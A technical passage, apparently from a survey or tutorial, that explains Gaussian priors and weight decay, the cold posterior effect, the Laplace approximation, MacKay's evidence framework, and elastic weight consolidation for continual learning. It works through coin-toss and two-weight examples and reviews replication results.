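The peak moves further when the posterior is wider. If the posterior over w is Gaussian, changing coordinates to u = eʷ multiplies the density by e⁻ʷ, which lowers the value of w at the peak by 1 divided by the precision. The shift is 0.0005 at a precision of 2,000 and 2 at a precision of 0.5. The choice of coordinates therefore matters most for weights that the data barely constrain, and large networks have many such weights.

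For scale-invariant weights, whether a MAP estimate exists depends on the coordinates. There is none in terms of the d weights themselves, because the posterior density keeps rising as the length of the weight vector shrinks. If we describe the same posterior by a length r and a direction, the change of variables multiplies the density by rᵈ⁻¹, and the density peaks at r = √((d − 1)/α), where α is the prior precision. The MAP direction is the one with the highest likelihood.

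### Does a Gaussian prior suit neural networks?

Algebra can show whether an L2 penalty corresponds to a Gaussian prior, but whether that prior is a good one is an empirical question. The best-known evidence against it comes from Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* They drew many networks from an approximate posterior, averaged the networks' predictions, and varied a temperature T by raising the posterior density to the power 1/T. For a Gaussian posterior, T = 0.1 makes the precision ten times higher without moving the peak, as if each example counted ten times and the prior were ten times as precise.

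If the model is right, T = 1 should give the best predictions. For a ResNet-20 classifying CIFAR-10 images, T = 1 did worse than a single network trained by SGD, while temperatures below 0.1 did much better. For a network that classified film reviews, the best temperatures were roughly between 0.01 and 0.2. This improvement at temperatures below 1 became known as the cold posterior effect.

Wenzel and colleagues suspected that the prior was the cause. When they drew ResNet-20 weights from a Gaussian with variance 1, a typical network favoured the same few classes for every image. Changing the variance didn't remove the effect. On artificial data generated from the prior, however, T = 1 was best.

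In *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*, Fortuin, Ober and colleagues (2021) examined the weights of networks they had trained by SGD without any penalty, so that a prior would not influence the result. Small networks trained on handwritten digits had more very large weights than a Gaussian would produce, and a Laplace distribution, which Williams had recommended in 1994, fitted the tails reasonably well. In a ResNet-20, the early layers had heavy tails and the later ones were close to Gaussian. Neighbouring weights within an image filter were also strongly correlated, which is inconsistent with a prior that treats every weight as independent.

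Heavy-tailed priors improved the accuracy of fully connected networks and removed the cold posterior effect in them. In ResNets, correlated priors improved accuracy but slightly increased the effect, so a bad prior can't fully explain it.

A rival explanation is that the likelihood is misspecified. Aitchison (2020) notes in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* that benchmark creators curate their datasets carefully. If they keep only images with clear labels, each label is stronger evidence than the usual likelihood assumes, and a lower temperature partly corrects for this.

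Another explanation is data augmentation, which means training on flipped and shifted copies of each image. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) used a much more exact sampling method, using as much compute on CIFAR-10 as more than 60 million passes of SGD through the data. Without augmentation, T = 1 beat both SGD and large ensembles of separately trained networks. Rerunning Wenzel and colleagues' code with augmentation turned off also removed the effect. A wide range of Gaussian variances worked well, and on film reviews a Gaussian prior gave 86.6% accuracy, against 86.9% for a heavier-tailed one. However, the same sampled networks did worse than SGD on corrupted images.

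Later work has not settled on one cause. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduced the effect with each of the three factors in its title alone. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) still described the effect as not completely explained. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) argues that a wrong prior or likelihood produces the effect only when the posterior underfits the data.

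The method used to approximate the posterior also seems to matter. Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, compared Gaussian, Laplace, Cauchy and Student-t priors on three image datasets without augmentation. With any given method, the four priors gave almost the same accuracy at every temperature, but the choice of method made a much larger difference. Methods that fit a single Gaussian to the posterior, including a Laplace approximation with a diagonal precision matrix, tended to do better at low temperatures.

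The Gaussian therefore describes the weights of many trained networks poorly, but it is often an adequate prior for making predictions. The last result is more troubling for continual learning, because it suggests that the precision of a fitted Gaussian may need rescaling before it is useful.

### When the Gaussian-prior interpretation holds

| Training method | What the weights minimise, if training settles | Gaussian-prior interpretation |
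|---|---|---|
| SGD with decay, or with an L2 penalty | The loss plus an L2 penalty | Exact |
| Adam with an L2 penalty in the loss | The same, by a different path | Exact |
| AdamW with nearly constant gradient scales | The loss plus a penalty weighted by those scales | Approximate, with precisions taken from the data |
| AdamW on the full dataset | The loss, with a bound on the largest weight | Only a label |
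| Any of these, for weights followed by normalisation | No minimum in the L2 cases; the weights' length mainly sets the effective learning rate | Only a label |

Weight decay is exactly equivalent to a Gaussian prior only if the loss is also a true negative log-likelihood and the decay coefficient stays fixed. If training stops early, the weights are at best near the MAP estimate.

The same algebra applies to a penalty centred on the weights from an old task. If the penalty is part of the loss, SGD and Adam both preserve the stationary points of that loss. Applying the penalty separately from Adam's gradient update, as AdamW does with weight decay, would in effect multiply each weight's importance by the scale of its gradients on the new task, so the penalty would no longer match the old posterior.

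## How does the Laplace approximation describe what a network has learned?

The Laplace approximation uses the curvature of the loss at the trained weights to estimate the width of the posterior, which a MAP estimate leaves out. *Self-Supervised Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) traces the underlying method to Pierre-Simon Laplace in 1774. MacKay brought it to neural networks in the early 1990s.

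### From the loss to a Gaussian

Let L(w) be the negative log posterior, which is the summed training loss plus the L2 penalty, and let ŵ be the MAP estimate. Close to ŵ, a second-order Taylor expansion gives

L(w) ≈ L(ŵ) + gᵀ(w − ŵ) + ½(w − ŵ)ᵀA(w − ŵ)

where g is the gradient of L at ŵ and A is its Hessian there. At a minimum the slope is zero in every direction, so the term with g vanishes. The posterior is proportional to exp(−L), so

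p(w | D) ≈ constant · exp(−½(w − ŵ)ᵀA(w − ŵ))

This is a Gaussian with mean ŵ and precision matrix A. Since L is the data loss plus the penalty, A is the sum of their Hessians. The second derivative of (α/2)wᵢ² is α, and the penalty has no terms that mix two weights, so

A = H + αI

where H is the Hessian of the summed data loss and I is the identity matrix. Weight decay therefore does more than move the peak towards zero: it also adds α to the precision in every direction. In a direction where the data loss is flat, the precision is α alone, and the Gaussian is as wide as the prior.

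*Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021) points out that this procedure does not change how the network is trained. Anyone with the data can fit the Gaussian afterwards, even to a network they have downloaded.

### Ten tosses of a coin

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability σ(w) = 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ), where w is the log-odds. A fair coin has w = 0, and w = 2 means an 88% chance of heads. A network that chooses between two classes turns its output into a probability with the same formula. Let the prior on w have mean 0 and precision 1, and suppose that ten tosses give eight heads. Then

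L(w) = −8w + 10 log(1 + eʷ) + ½w² + constant

The slope is −8 + 10σ(w) + w, which is zero at w ≈ 0.90, a 71% chance of heads. Without the prior, the estimate would be 1.39, or 80%. The second derivative is

10σ(w)(1 − σ(w)) + 1

which at the peak is 2.06 + 1 = 3.06. The data supply 2.06 of this precision and the prior supplies the other 1. The Gaussian therefore has a standard deviation of 0.57. With only one weight, numerical integration also gives the exact posterior.

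| | Laplace approximation | Exact posterior |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of w | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Standard deviation of w | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Probability that the coin favours tails | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| Probability that the chance of heads exceeds 88% | 2.7% | 4.0% |

The exact posterior is skewed to the right. The data's curvature, 10σ(1 − σ), shrinks as w grows, so the exact posterior falls more slowly on that side than the Gaussian, which uses the curvature at the peak for both sides. The errors are small near the centre and proportionally larger in the tails.

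With 80 heads in 100 tosses, the precision rises to 17.8, 1 of which still comes from the prior. The exact mean is then only about 0.015 from the peak.

### How the evidence chooses α

The coin example took α as given. MacKay's evidence framework, which he credits to Steve Gull and John Skilling, uses the same Gaussian to choose it. The evidence for a value of α is the probability of the data averaged over all weights that the prior allows. The average is an integral over the weights, and the Laplace approximation makes it easy:

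log p(D | α) ≈ log p(D | ŵ) − (α/2) Σ ŵᵢ² + (d/2) log α − ½ log det A

where d is the number of weights. The first term measures how well the network fits the data. The other terms together are the logarithm of what MacKay calls the Occam factor, which for a single weight is roughly the width of the posterior divided by the width of the prior. A very small α allows a close fit but spreads the prior over a huge range of weights, nearly all of which the data rule out, so the Occam factor is tiny. A very large α wastes little of the prior but spoils the fit. The best α lies in between, and it satisfies

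1/α = Σ ŵᵢ² / γ, where γ = Σ λₐ/(λₐ + α)

Here the λₐ are the eigenvalues of H, which measure the curvature that the data contribute along each of H's principal directions. In ridge regression, the same fraction λₐ/(λₐ + α) gave the share of the least-squares estimate that remains after the penalty. It is close to 1 in directions where the data determine the weights well and close to 0 where the prior mostly determines them. MacKay calls γ the effective number of well-determined parameters. For a model with three weights, α = 1 and eigenvalues of 100, 1 and 0.01, γ = 0.99 + 0.50 + 0.01 = 1.50.

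The formula estimates the prior variance, 1/α, as an average squared weight, but with a divisor other than d. The prior has already shrunk the weights to roughly zero along the poorly determined directions, so those directions add almost nothing to the sum of squares, and dividing by d would make the estimate too small.

In practice, the network trains with an initial α, the formula gives a new one, and the two steps alternate. For the coin, α = 1 gives γ = 0.67 and a revised α of 0.84, and further rounds settle near 0.76. One coin is a poor basis for choosing α, because MacKay's approximate error bar on log α, √(2/γ), is about 1.7 here, so α could easily be five times larger or smaller. He considers γ ≈ 3 to be often enough, because changing α by a factor of e usually changes the predictions little.

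In MacKay's experiments, networks with higher evidence tended to have lower test error. Thodberg applied the framework to spectroscopy at the Danish Meat Research Institute and, in *Bayesian Backprop in Action*, also found that the networks with the highest evidence generalised well.

MacKay tested the method more publicly in 1993, in *Bayesian Non-Linear Modeling for the Prediction Competition*, by predicting a building's energy use from the weather and the time. He gave the weights from each input their own α, so that optimising the evidence could suppress irrelevant inputs, and in one part of the contest he optimised 28 of these constants at once. He won by a clear margin. However, he had trouble computing the evidence of whole networks numerically, so he ranked them by their held-out error instead. When he retrained the final networks with just three constants, the typical test error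 rose from 64.7 to 71.2 for electricity and from 0.642 to 0.668 for cooling water, but fell from 0.532 to 0.495 for heating water. The separate constants probably helped, but they don't explain most of his lead.

### Maximise the evidence or integrate α out?

Bayes' rule prescribes averaging over an unknown quantity such as α rather than choosing its single best value. Wolpert argues that this average is exact and easier to compute, because it has a closed form that holds for every dataset. He also proves that if someone is uncertain about α, their overall prior on the weights can't be a Gaussian of this kind. He therefore sees an α fitted to the data as a data-dependent approximation to a prior that shouldn't depend on the data.

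Wolpert also made fair criticisms of the early experiments. In one, the test error hardly changed as α varied by three orders of magnitude, so almost any method would have found a good value. In another, the evidence at first did not track test error, and MacKay fixed this by changing the decay scheme while looking at the test set. Wolpert says that MacKay should have used a separate validation set, but that anyone with a validation set could use it to choose α directly.

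MacKay replied that the integral is exact, but that fitting a Gaussian at the peak of the result can be disastrous. Suppose we measure a property of four widgets, each with noise variance 1, and get 3.2, −3.2, 2.8 and −2.8. Maximising the evidence gives α = 0.124 and estimates of about ±2.8 and ±2.5, each with an error bar of 0.9. Integrating α out first gives nearly the same answer.

If we add four widgets that nobody has measured, they contribute nothing to γ or to the sum of squares, so the evidence method gives the same α and the same estimates as before. The peak of the integrated posterior, however, moves almost to zero. The widget measured at 3.2 is now estimated at 0.04, with an error bar of 0.11, although we have learned nothing new about it. The peak of a density is again a poor guide to where the probability is. A network with many poorly determined weights has the same problem.

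Wolpert is right about the exact posterior, but the Laplace approximation keeps only one Gaussian, so it matters more here that MacKay is right about which Gaussian better represents that posterior. MacKay's defence requires the evidence to have a single sharp peak. Even then, his Gaussian can be too narrow along the line from the origin to ŵ, because α is uncertain and changing it stretches or shrinks all the weights together.

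The method is still used. Daxberger and colleagues report that retuning the prior variance usually helps when fitting a Laplace approximation. They recommend using the evidence to do this, which they consider more principled than cross-validation because it needs no validation data.

### Why large networks use the Fisher instead

The full Hessian of a large network has far too many entries to store. The loss can also curve downwards in some directions at the point where training stops, but a Gaussian's precision matrix must be positive in every direction. If the prior's α is too small to compensate, the formula gives a function that grows without limit in those directions, which is not a Gaussian. *Walking on the Fiber* (2025) notes that the Hessian is often not positive definite in networks with more weights than the data can determine.

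The usual substitute is the model Fisher. For each training input xₙ, consider the labels y that the network itself would produce if we drew them from its predicted probabilities. For each such label, take the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the weights and multiply it by its own transpose. The model Fisher is the average over labels and inputs:

F = (1/N) Σₙ E[∇log p(y | xₙ, w) ∇log p(y | xₙ, w)ᵀ], with y drawn from p(y | xₙ, w)

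Each diagonal entry of F is the average squared gradient for one weight. For any direction v, vᵀFv is the average of (v · gradient)². An average of squares can't be negative, so the quadratic vᵀFv never curves downwards.

F is built from first derivatives, yet it measures curvature. The network's probabilities for the possible labels always add to 1, whatever the weights are. Differentiating that sum once shows that the gradient of log p, averaged over the network's own labels, is zero. Differentiating again gives

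E[∇²log p] + E[∇log p ∇log pᵀ] = 0

so F is the average Hessian of −log p when the labels come from the model. H uses the observed labels instead, as Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, explains. If the observed labels are distributed as the network predicts, H is close to NF, and the posterior precision is approximately NF + αI. The factor N appears because F is an average and H is a sum.

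For the coin, the gradient of log p is 1 − σ for heads and −σ for tails. The model gives these outcomes probabilities σ and 1 − σ, so the average squared gradient is σ(1 − σ) = 0.206. Ten tosses give 2.06, which is exactly the data's contribution to the precision. The match is exact even though the coin landed heads 80% of the time and the model predicts 71%, because the curvature of −log p with respect to the log-odds is the same for heads and tails. Averaging the squared gradient over the observed tosses instead gives the empirical Fisher, which is 0.168 per toss.

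In a network, the outputs depend on the weights in a complicated way, and the chain rule splits the Hessian into two parts:

H = Σₙ JₙᵀBₙJₙ + Σₙ Σₖ rₙₖ∇²fₖ(xₙ)

Jₙ contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, Bₙ is the curvature of the loss with respect to the outputs, and rₙₖ is the slope of the loss with respect to output k. The first sum is the Gauss–Newton matrix, which the Hessian would equal if the outputs were linear functions of the weights. For squared error with known noise, and for cross-entropy when the outputs are the raw scores before conversion to probabilities, Bₙ doesn't depend on the label, so the Gauss–Newton matrix equals NF.

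Replacing H with NF then means dropping the second sum. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, prove a bound on the resulting error that shrinks with the slopes rₙₖ and reaches zero if the network fits the data perfectly. The bound is of limited use in classification, because a perfect fit means a probability of 1 for every correct label, and the Fisher then goes to zero too, as σ(1 − σ) does for the coin.

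Martens speculates that the dropped part may be less trustworthy anyway, because it can change sign over short distances while the Gauss–Newton part stays non-negative. A firmer advantage is that non-negative contributions from different examples can't cancel, so a subset of the data gives a more reliable estimate. F still has as many entries as H, so practical methods keep only its diagonal or compress it in some other way.

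### Where networks break the assumptions

#### Training stops early

The derivation dropped the gradient term because ŵ is a minimum. Suppose training on the coin stops short of the minimum, at w = 0.5, where the slope is −1.28 and the curvature is 3.35. Keeping the slope term would centre the Gaussian at 0.5 + 1.28/3.35 = 0.88, close to the true peak. The standard recipe ignores the slope and centres the Gaussian at 0.5, about 0.7 standard deviations too low. In continual learning, the penalty would then pull the weight toward 0.5, even though a higher value fits the old data better.

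#### Flat directions

Suppose a network has two weights in series, so its output is w₁w₂x. It is trained on 100 examples with x = 1, an average target of 1 and noise variance 1, and the prior precision is α = 1. The data determine only the product of the weights, so every point on the curve w₁w₂ = 1 fits equally well. Adding the prior gives a posterior mode at w₁ = w₂ ≈ 0.995. The Laplace approximation there has precision 198 in the direction that changes both weights equally, but only 2 in the direction that raises one and lowers the other by the same amount.

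With a precision of 2, moving one standard deviation raises w₁ by 0.5 and lowers w₂ by 0.5. Under the Gaussian, this move raises the negative log posterior by 0.5, but the actual rise is 3.6 because the product w₁w₂ falls to 0.74. The good solutions lie along a curve, while the Gaussian extends along a straight line that leaves it. The Gauss–Newton matrix makes the problem worse because it gives a precision of only 1 in this direction, the same as the prior.

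More data doesn't help. With 1,000 examples, the precision in the flat direction is still 2, but the same move now raises the negative log posterior by about 32.

The standard result that the Laplace approximation's relative error shrinks in proportion to 1/n for n examples requires regularity conditions, and *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019) points out that one of them is an invertible Fisher. Models that violate this condition are called singular. The two-weight network is singular everywhere, and *The Loss Kernel* (2025) describes neural networks of virtually any architecture as singular. Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, conclude that the Laplace approximation is "not appropriate" for them. The 1/n result therefore doesn't justify a common defence of the approximation, which *Can Spectral-Clipping Enable Better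 Learning While Forgetting Less for Low-Rank Adaptation?* (2026) bases on that result, that the huge datasets of deep learning make it more accurate. Adding α makes the precision matrix invertible, so the Gaussian exists, but that doesn't make it accurate.

Weights followed by a normalisation layer are scale-invariant, which adds more flat directions. *Adapting the Linearised Laplace Model Evidence for Modern Deep Learning* (2022) recommends a separate prior precision for each group of weights that a normalisation layer rescales, so that the arbitrary scale of one group doesn't affect the predicted uncertainty.

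Networks with weights drawn from the Gaussian often underfit, predicting much worse than the trained network at its centre, as the two-weight network does when the product of its weights drops to 0.74. *Optimality of Sub-network Laplace Approximations* (2026) describes the usual remedy, the linearised Laplace approximation, which replaces the network with a linear function of its weights around ŵ when making predictions. In the linearised two-weight network, raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount doesn't change the output, so a Gaussian that is wide in that direction doesn't make the predictions worse. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) argues that predictions should use the linearised network because the Gauss–Newton matrix is already computed as if the network were linear in its weights.

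With such refinements, Daxberger and colleagues found that the approximation was competitive with more popular ways of estimating uncertainty and required less computation. But their result is about predictions near a fixed set of weights. In continual learning the weights move, and performance on the old task depends on the actual, nonlinear network.

#### Several separate peaks

The two-weight network fits equally well with both weights near −0.995, but a Gaussian around the positive solution gives this second peak almost no probability. Larger networks have many more peaks, if only because swapping two hidden units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the function unchanged. The approximation can miss these copies without affecting predictions, but missing a peak where the network computes a different function does affect them, and may also hide a solution that would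 suit the next task better.

MacKay suggests fitting a Gaussian at each peak of the posterior and adding the Gaussians together. *Multi-modal Laplace-based sampling* (2026) uses this idea to sample from the posteriors of very small networks. These posteriors had two peaks for networks with two or four parameters and eight peaks for seven parameters. Nobody can list the peaks for a network with millions of weights, so *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (2026) treats the Laplace approximation as a pragmatic, local estimate around one trained solution and judges it by its predictions.

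## How does elastic weight consolidation turn an old posterior into a penalty?

If the Laplace approximation's Gaussian for task A becomes the prior for task B, its negative logarithm is a quadratic penalty on moving away from the old weights. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) simplifies this penalty so that it needs only two extra numbers per weight. Kirkpatrick and colleagues motivated EWC with neuroscience as well as Bayes' rule.

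### Synapses and springs

When a mouse learns a skill, some of its excitatory synapses grow stronger, and the dendritic spines that carry them get larger. Kirkpatrick and colleagues cite experiments in which the spines stayed enlarged while the mouse learned other tasks, and the mouse could still perform the skill months later. When experimenters erased only those spines, the mouse lost the skill. This suggests that the brain protects a skill by making the synapses that support it harder to change, a process called synaptic consolidation.

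DeepMind's *Enabling Continual Learning in Neural Networks* contrasts synaptic consolidation, which EWC imitates, with systems consolidation, in which the brain copies memories from its fast-learning parts to its slow-learning parts by recalling them, for instance in dreams. Replay resembles systems consolidation. EWC is called "elastic" because, after task A, it pulls each weight back towards its old value like a spring, and the spring is stiffer for weights that matter more to task A.

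The analogy suggests that stiffness should vary between weights, but it doesn't give a formula. DeepMind hopes the method's success will also support the neuroscientific theory. That support is limited, because a working algorithm shows only that such a mechanism could preserve skills in a large network, not that brains use it.

### The derivation for two tasks

Let D_A and D_B be the data from the two tasks. If the two datasets are independent once the weights are known, Bayes' rule gives

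p(w | D_A, D_B) = p(D_B | w) · p(w | D_A) / p(D_B | D_A)

The posterior after task A has taken the place of the prior. Taking negative logarithms gives

−log p(w | D_A, D_B) = L_B(w) − log p(w | D_A) + log p(D_B | D_A)

where L_B is the summed loss on task B. Task A's data affect the weights only through the middle term.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues write log p(D_B) in place of the last term. Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, points out that this is a mistake. Even though the datasets come from separate tasks, learning about A changes what we believe about the weights, and so changes how probable the data from B are. In the one-weight network from earlier, where task A's targets average 3 and task B's average −1, the probability density of B's data is about 118 times lower after seeing A than before. The mistake doesn't affect EWC, because the term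 doesn't contain the weights and the method never computes it. It would matter if someone wanted to use the evidence from both tasks to choose α.

The middle term is the one that needs approximating. Let ŵ be the MAP estimate after task A, N_A the number of examples in A, and Fᵢ the diagonal entry of the Fisher for weight i. The Laplace approximation, with the Fisher in place of the Hessian and only the diagonal kept, turns the objective for task B into

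L_B(w) + ½ Σ (N_A Fᵢ + α)(wᵢ − ŵᵢ)²

Kirkpatrick and colleagues minimise a simpler function:

L_B(w) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − ŵᵢ)²

Five approximations separate this formula from Bayes' rule:

1. A Gaussian replaces the posterior after task A. It is accurate only near ŵ, and only if training reached a minimum.
2. The Fisher replaces the Hessian of the data loss. Huszár justifies this by assuming near-perfect predictions on task A.
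3. The diagonal replaces the full matrix. In the earlier loss ½(w₁ + w₂ − 3)², raising one weight by 5 and lowering the other by 5 costs nothing, but a diagonal penalty with the correct curvatures charges 25 for it.
4. A tuned number λ replaces the sample size N_A.
5. The prior precision α disappears.

The earlier discussion of the Laplace approximation covered the reasons for the first two. The third makes the method practical to compute, and the last two are specific to EWC.

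#### Replacing the sample size with λ

The derivation gives λ = N_A if L_B is a sum over examples. If the code averages the loss on B over its N_B examples, λ should be N_A/N_B, which is 1 for two tasks of equal size. In practice, researchers tune λ. Kirkpatrick and colleagues describe it as setting how important the old task is compared to the new one, and they chose λ = 400 for Atari games by a hyperparameter search.

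Huszár suggests that λ gives better control over the approximation, because a Laplace approximation fitted to limited data tends to be too narrow. That would be a reason to choose λ below N_A. However, Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) used values of 10,000 and 20,000 for tasks of equal size when they replicated the digit experiments. If their code averaged the loss, as is usual, these values are thousands of times larger than the Bayesian derivation gives. The way they computed the Fisher information may explain part of the gap, since the choice of method can change the best λ by orders of magnitude.

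Large values of λ can also make training unstable. With learning rate η, gradient descent on the penalty overshoots a weight's old value by more at each step once ηλFᵢ exceeds 2. At η = 0.001 and λ = 10,000, this happens to any weight with Fᵢ above 0.2. Loke and colleagues found that very high values of λ sometimes made the loss diverge.

Tuning λ makes EWC more useful, but it weakens the claim that the penalty is the old posterior. Multiplying the correct precision by ten has the same effect as pretending that task A had ten times as many examples. Tuning also requires a way to measure performance on old tasks, which means keeping some old data or having a similar sequence of tasks to tune on.

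#### Dropping the prior

The one-weight network shows the effect of leaving out α. Its exact answer after both tasks was (3 × 2 + 2 × (−1))/5 = 0.8, where 3 is the posterior precision after task A. Of that precision, 2 comes from the data and 1 from the prior.

EWC with the correct λ uses a penalty precision of 2, not 3, and gives (2 × 2 + 2 × (−1))/4 = 0.5. Keeping ordinary weight decay on during task B restores the missing precision but moves the answer further away, to 0.4. The old weight of 2 already includes the prior's pull towards zero, so applying decay again counts that pull twice. Decay towards zero can be combined correctly with a penalty for task A only if the penalty is anchored at 3, the maximum-likelihood estimate from A.

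α makes little difference to a weight with N_A Fᵢ in the thousands. It matters most for weights that task A barely constrains. If Fᵢ is zero, EWC puts no penalty on moving the weight, whereas the full formula would still hold it to its old value with precision α.

### How EWC differs from weight decay

Both penalties are negative logarithms of Gaussian priors, and a uniform anchor comes between them.

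| Penalty | Formula | Anchor | Precision for weight i |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay (as an L2 penalty) | (α/2) Σ wᵢ² | 0 | α |
| Uniform anchor | (α/2) Σ (wᵢ − ŵᵢ)² | Old weight ŵᵢ | α |
| EWC | (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − ŵᵢ)² | Old weight ŵᵢ | λFᵢ |

Weight decay encodes a belief about the weights held before any data arrived. When a network moves on to task B, that belief is out of date, and shrinking the weights towards zero can damage what the network learned from task A. EWC takes the precisions of its prior from data, as AdamW does in effect when gradient noise is heavy. This is legitimate in EWC because the data come from task A and the prior is for task B.

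Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, compared all three penalties for fine-tuning, in which an image network trained on a huge dataset trains further on a small one. Every penalty anchored at the old weights did better than weight decay. The output layer was new and had no old weights, so they kept ordinary weight decay there. They recommend the uniform anchor as the standard baseline. Their aim was good performance on the new task, for which even a rough preference for the old weights may be enough. Protecting the old task is more demanding, because the penalty has to identify which weights can move.

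### The algorithm and its cost

For two tasks, EWC works as follows:

1. Train the network on task A in the usual way and save a copy of the final weights ŵ.
2. Run examples from A through the trained network. For each one, compute the gradient of the log-likelihood, using labels from the network's own predictions, and square it separately for each weight. The average over examples is Fᵢ.
3. Discard the data from A.
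4. Train on task B, starting from ŵ. At each step, add λFᵢ(wᵢ − ŵᵢ) to the gradient of the new loss for weight i.

At the start of task B, every weight is at its anchor, so the penalty has no effect on the first step. The penalty's gradient for each weight then grows in proportion to the weight's distance from its anchor.

EWC stores three numbers for each weight: its current value, its old value and its importance. Storage would grow with each task if every task had a separate penalty, but the penalties can be merged.

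Kirkpatrick and colleagues describe elastic weight consolidation's run time as linear in the number of weights and the number of training examples. They mention two earlier quadratic penalties that needed much more computation. One, by Robert French and Nick Chater in 2002, recomputed the curvature at every sample, and the other, a 2013 method called ELLA, had to invert matrices whose dimension equals the number of weights. The number of outputs also matters, because the exact diagonal requires a sum over every possible label, as Zenke, Poole and Ganguli note in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence* (2017). That sum is manageable for ten digits but much longer for a language model, which chooses between tens of thousands of tokens.

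van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, measured the actual cost for five tasks on one graphics card. The table lists the total training time in seconds.

| Data | No EWC | EWC, exact Fisher on all examples | EWC, exact Fisher on 500 examples per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 53 | 121 | 58 |
| CIFAR-10 images | 627 | 972 | 668 |

The penalty adds little computing time, and most of the extra time goes into computing the Fisher information. Estimating it from 500 examples lowered accuracy on the digits only slightly, from 99.12% to 98.93%.

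Van de Ven also notes that the original paper had no official code and did not explain how to compute the Fisher. *Three scenarios for continual learning* (2019) reports that the original paper turned out to have used the "true" Fisher, with labels taken from the model. Many later implementations compute the Fisher differently, so two papers that report results for "EWC" may have tested different penalties.

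### A network with two weights

Suppose that training on task A ended at weights (1, 1), with importances of 100 and 1. These are full curvatures, with the sample size included, so the correct λ is 1. Near the old solution, task A's loss rises by

½[100(w₁ − 1)² + (w₂ − 1)²]

Let the loss on task B be 5(w₁² + w₂²), which is lowest when both weights are zero. The loss on task A is a hundred times more sensitive to w₁ than to w₂.

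With no penalty, training on B moves both weights to 0 and raises the loss on A by 50.5. A uniform anchor of stiffness k moves each weight to k/(k + 10), because the loss on B has curvature 10 for each weight. With k = 50.5, the average of the two importances, both weights end at 0.83. EWC uses each weight's own importance as k, so the first weight ends at 100/110 = 0.91 and the second at 1/11 = 0.09.

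| Method | Final weights | Rise in loss on A | Loss on B | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | (0, 0) | 50.50 | 0.00 | 50.50 |
| Uniform anchor, stiffness 50.5 | (0.83, 0.83) | 1.38 | 6.97 | 8.35 |
| EWC, λ = 1 | (0.91, 0.09) | 0.83 | 4.17 | 5.00 |
| EWC, λ = 0.1 | (0.50, 0.01) | 12.99 | 1.25 | 14.24 |
| EWC, λ = 10 | (0.99, 0.50) | 0.13 | 6.15 | 6.28 |

No other uniform stiffness gives a combined loss below 8.35, because any value high enough to protect the first weight holds the second too tightly. EWC with λ = 1 does better on both tasks. Its combined loss of 5.00 is the lowest possible, the same as training on A and B together would give, because in this example the old loss is exactly quadratic and the weights don't interact.

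The last two rows show how much the result depends on λ. When λ is ten times too small, EWC does worse than the best uniform anchor, even though its relative importances are exactly right. A λ ten times too large does less harm in this example, though it leaves the second weight stuck halfway.

### Random patterns

The published version of Kirkpatrick and colleagues' paper includes a test simple enough to solve mathematically. A linear network with 1,000 weights learns to associate each random pattern with one of two outcomes, and each new pattern interferes slightly with the others. A pattern counts as remembered if its signal is stronger than the interference.

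For about the first 1,000 patterns, plain gradient descent and EWC forget the first pattern at a similar rate, with the signal falling in proportion to 1/√t after t patterns. After that, the signal decays exponentially under gradient descent but continues its slower fall under EWC. When the network is roughly at capacity, EWC retains more of the patterns.

Once a network is past capacity, EWC does worse than plain gradient descent. The total importance it assigns to the weights grows with every pattern, so the weights become harder to change. The network can end up unable to recall old patterns or store new ones, whereas one trained with plain gradient descent can still recall recent patterns. Kirkpatrick and colleagues did not see this failure in their more realistic experiments, probably because those networks were well below capacity. But EWC has no way to relax the penalty for old tasks,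 so a long enough sequence should eventually cause trouble.

### Permuted MNIST

The main supervised test used permuted MNIST. Its tasks are equally difficult, but each shuffling of the pixels needs a different solution, at least in the layers near the input. Kirkpatrick and colleagues first trained a network with two hidden layers of 400 units on three permutations, for 20 passes through the data each. They compared three methods:

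- With plain SGD, accuracy on the first task fell sharply once training on the second began, and it continued to fall with further training.
- With a uniform anchor, the first task suffered much less, but the network couldn't learn the second properly.
- With EWC, the network learned the new tasks and kept its accuracy on the old ones.

The uniform anchor is the most informative comparison because its penalty has the same form as EWC's and pulls toward the same old weights. Its failure suggests that EWC succeeds because of its importances, and that staying near the old weights isn't enough. The two-weight example shows the same pattern.

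They then extended the sequence to ten permutations and compared EWC with SGD plus dropout, which switches off random units during training. Dropout was the strongest standard defence against forgetting at the time, but earlier work had achieved reasonable results on at most two permutations. For each method, they searched 50 random combinations of settings, with hidden layers of 400 to 2,000 units. As the number of tasks grew, average accuracy fell steadily with SGD plus dropout but only modestly with EWC. The paper plots these results as curves and doesn't include a table of accuracies.

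Loke and colleagues confirmed that EWC beats both SGD and a uniform anchor on three permutations, but they couldn't fully match the original accuracy. On ten permutations, with ten passes through the data for each, EWC was clearly better on the first task but not on the average over all tasks. They wonder whether the original results depended on undisclosed training tricks. However, they added batch normalisation to their network and had limited computing power for tuning, so this is weak evidence against the original. Zenke and colleagues got accuracies comparable to the published EWC curve using a different measure of importance and hidden layers of 2,000 units, which shows that such results are achievable.

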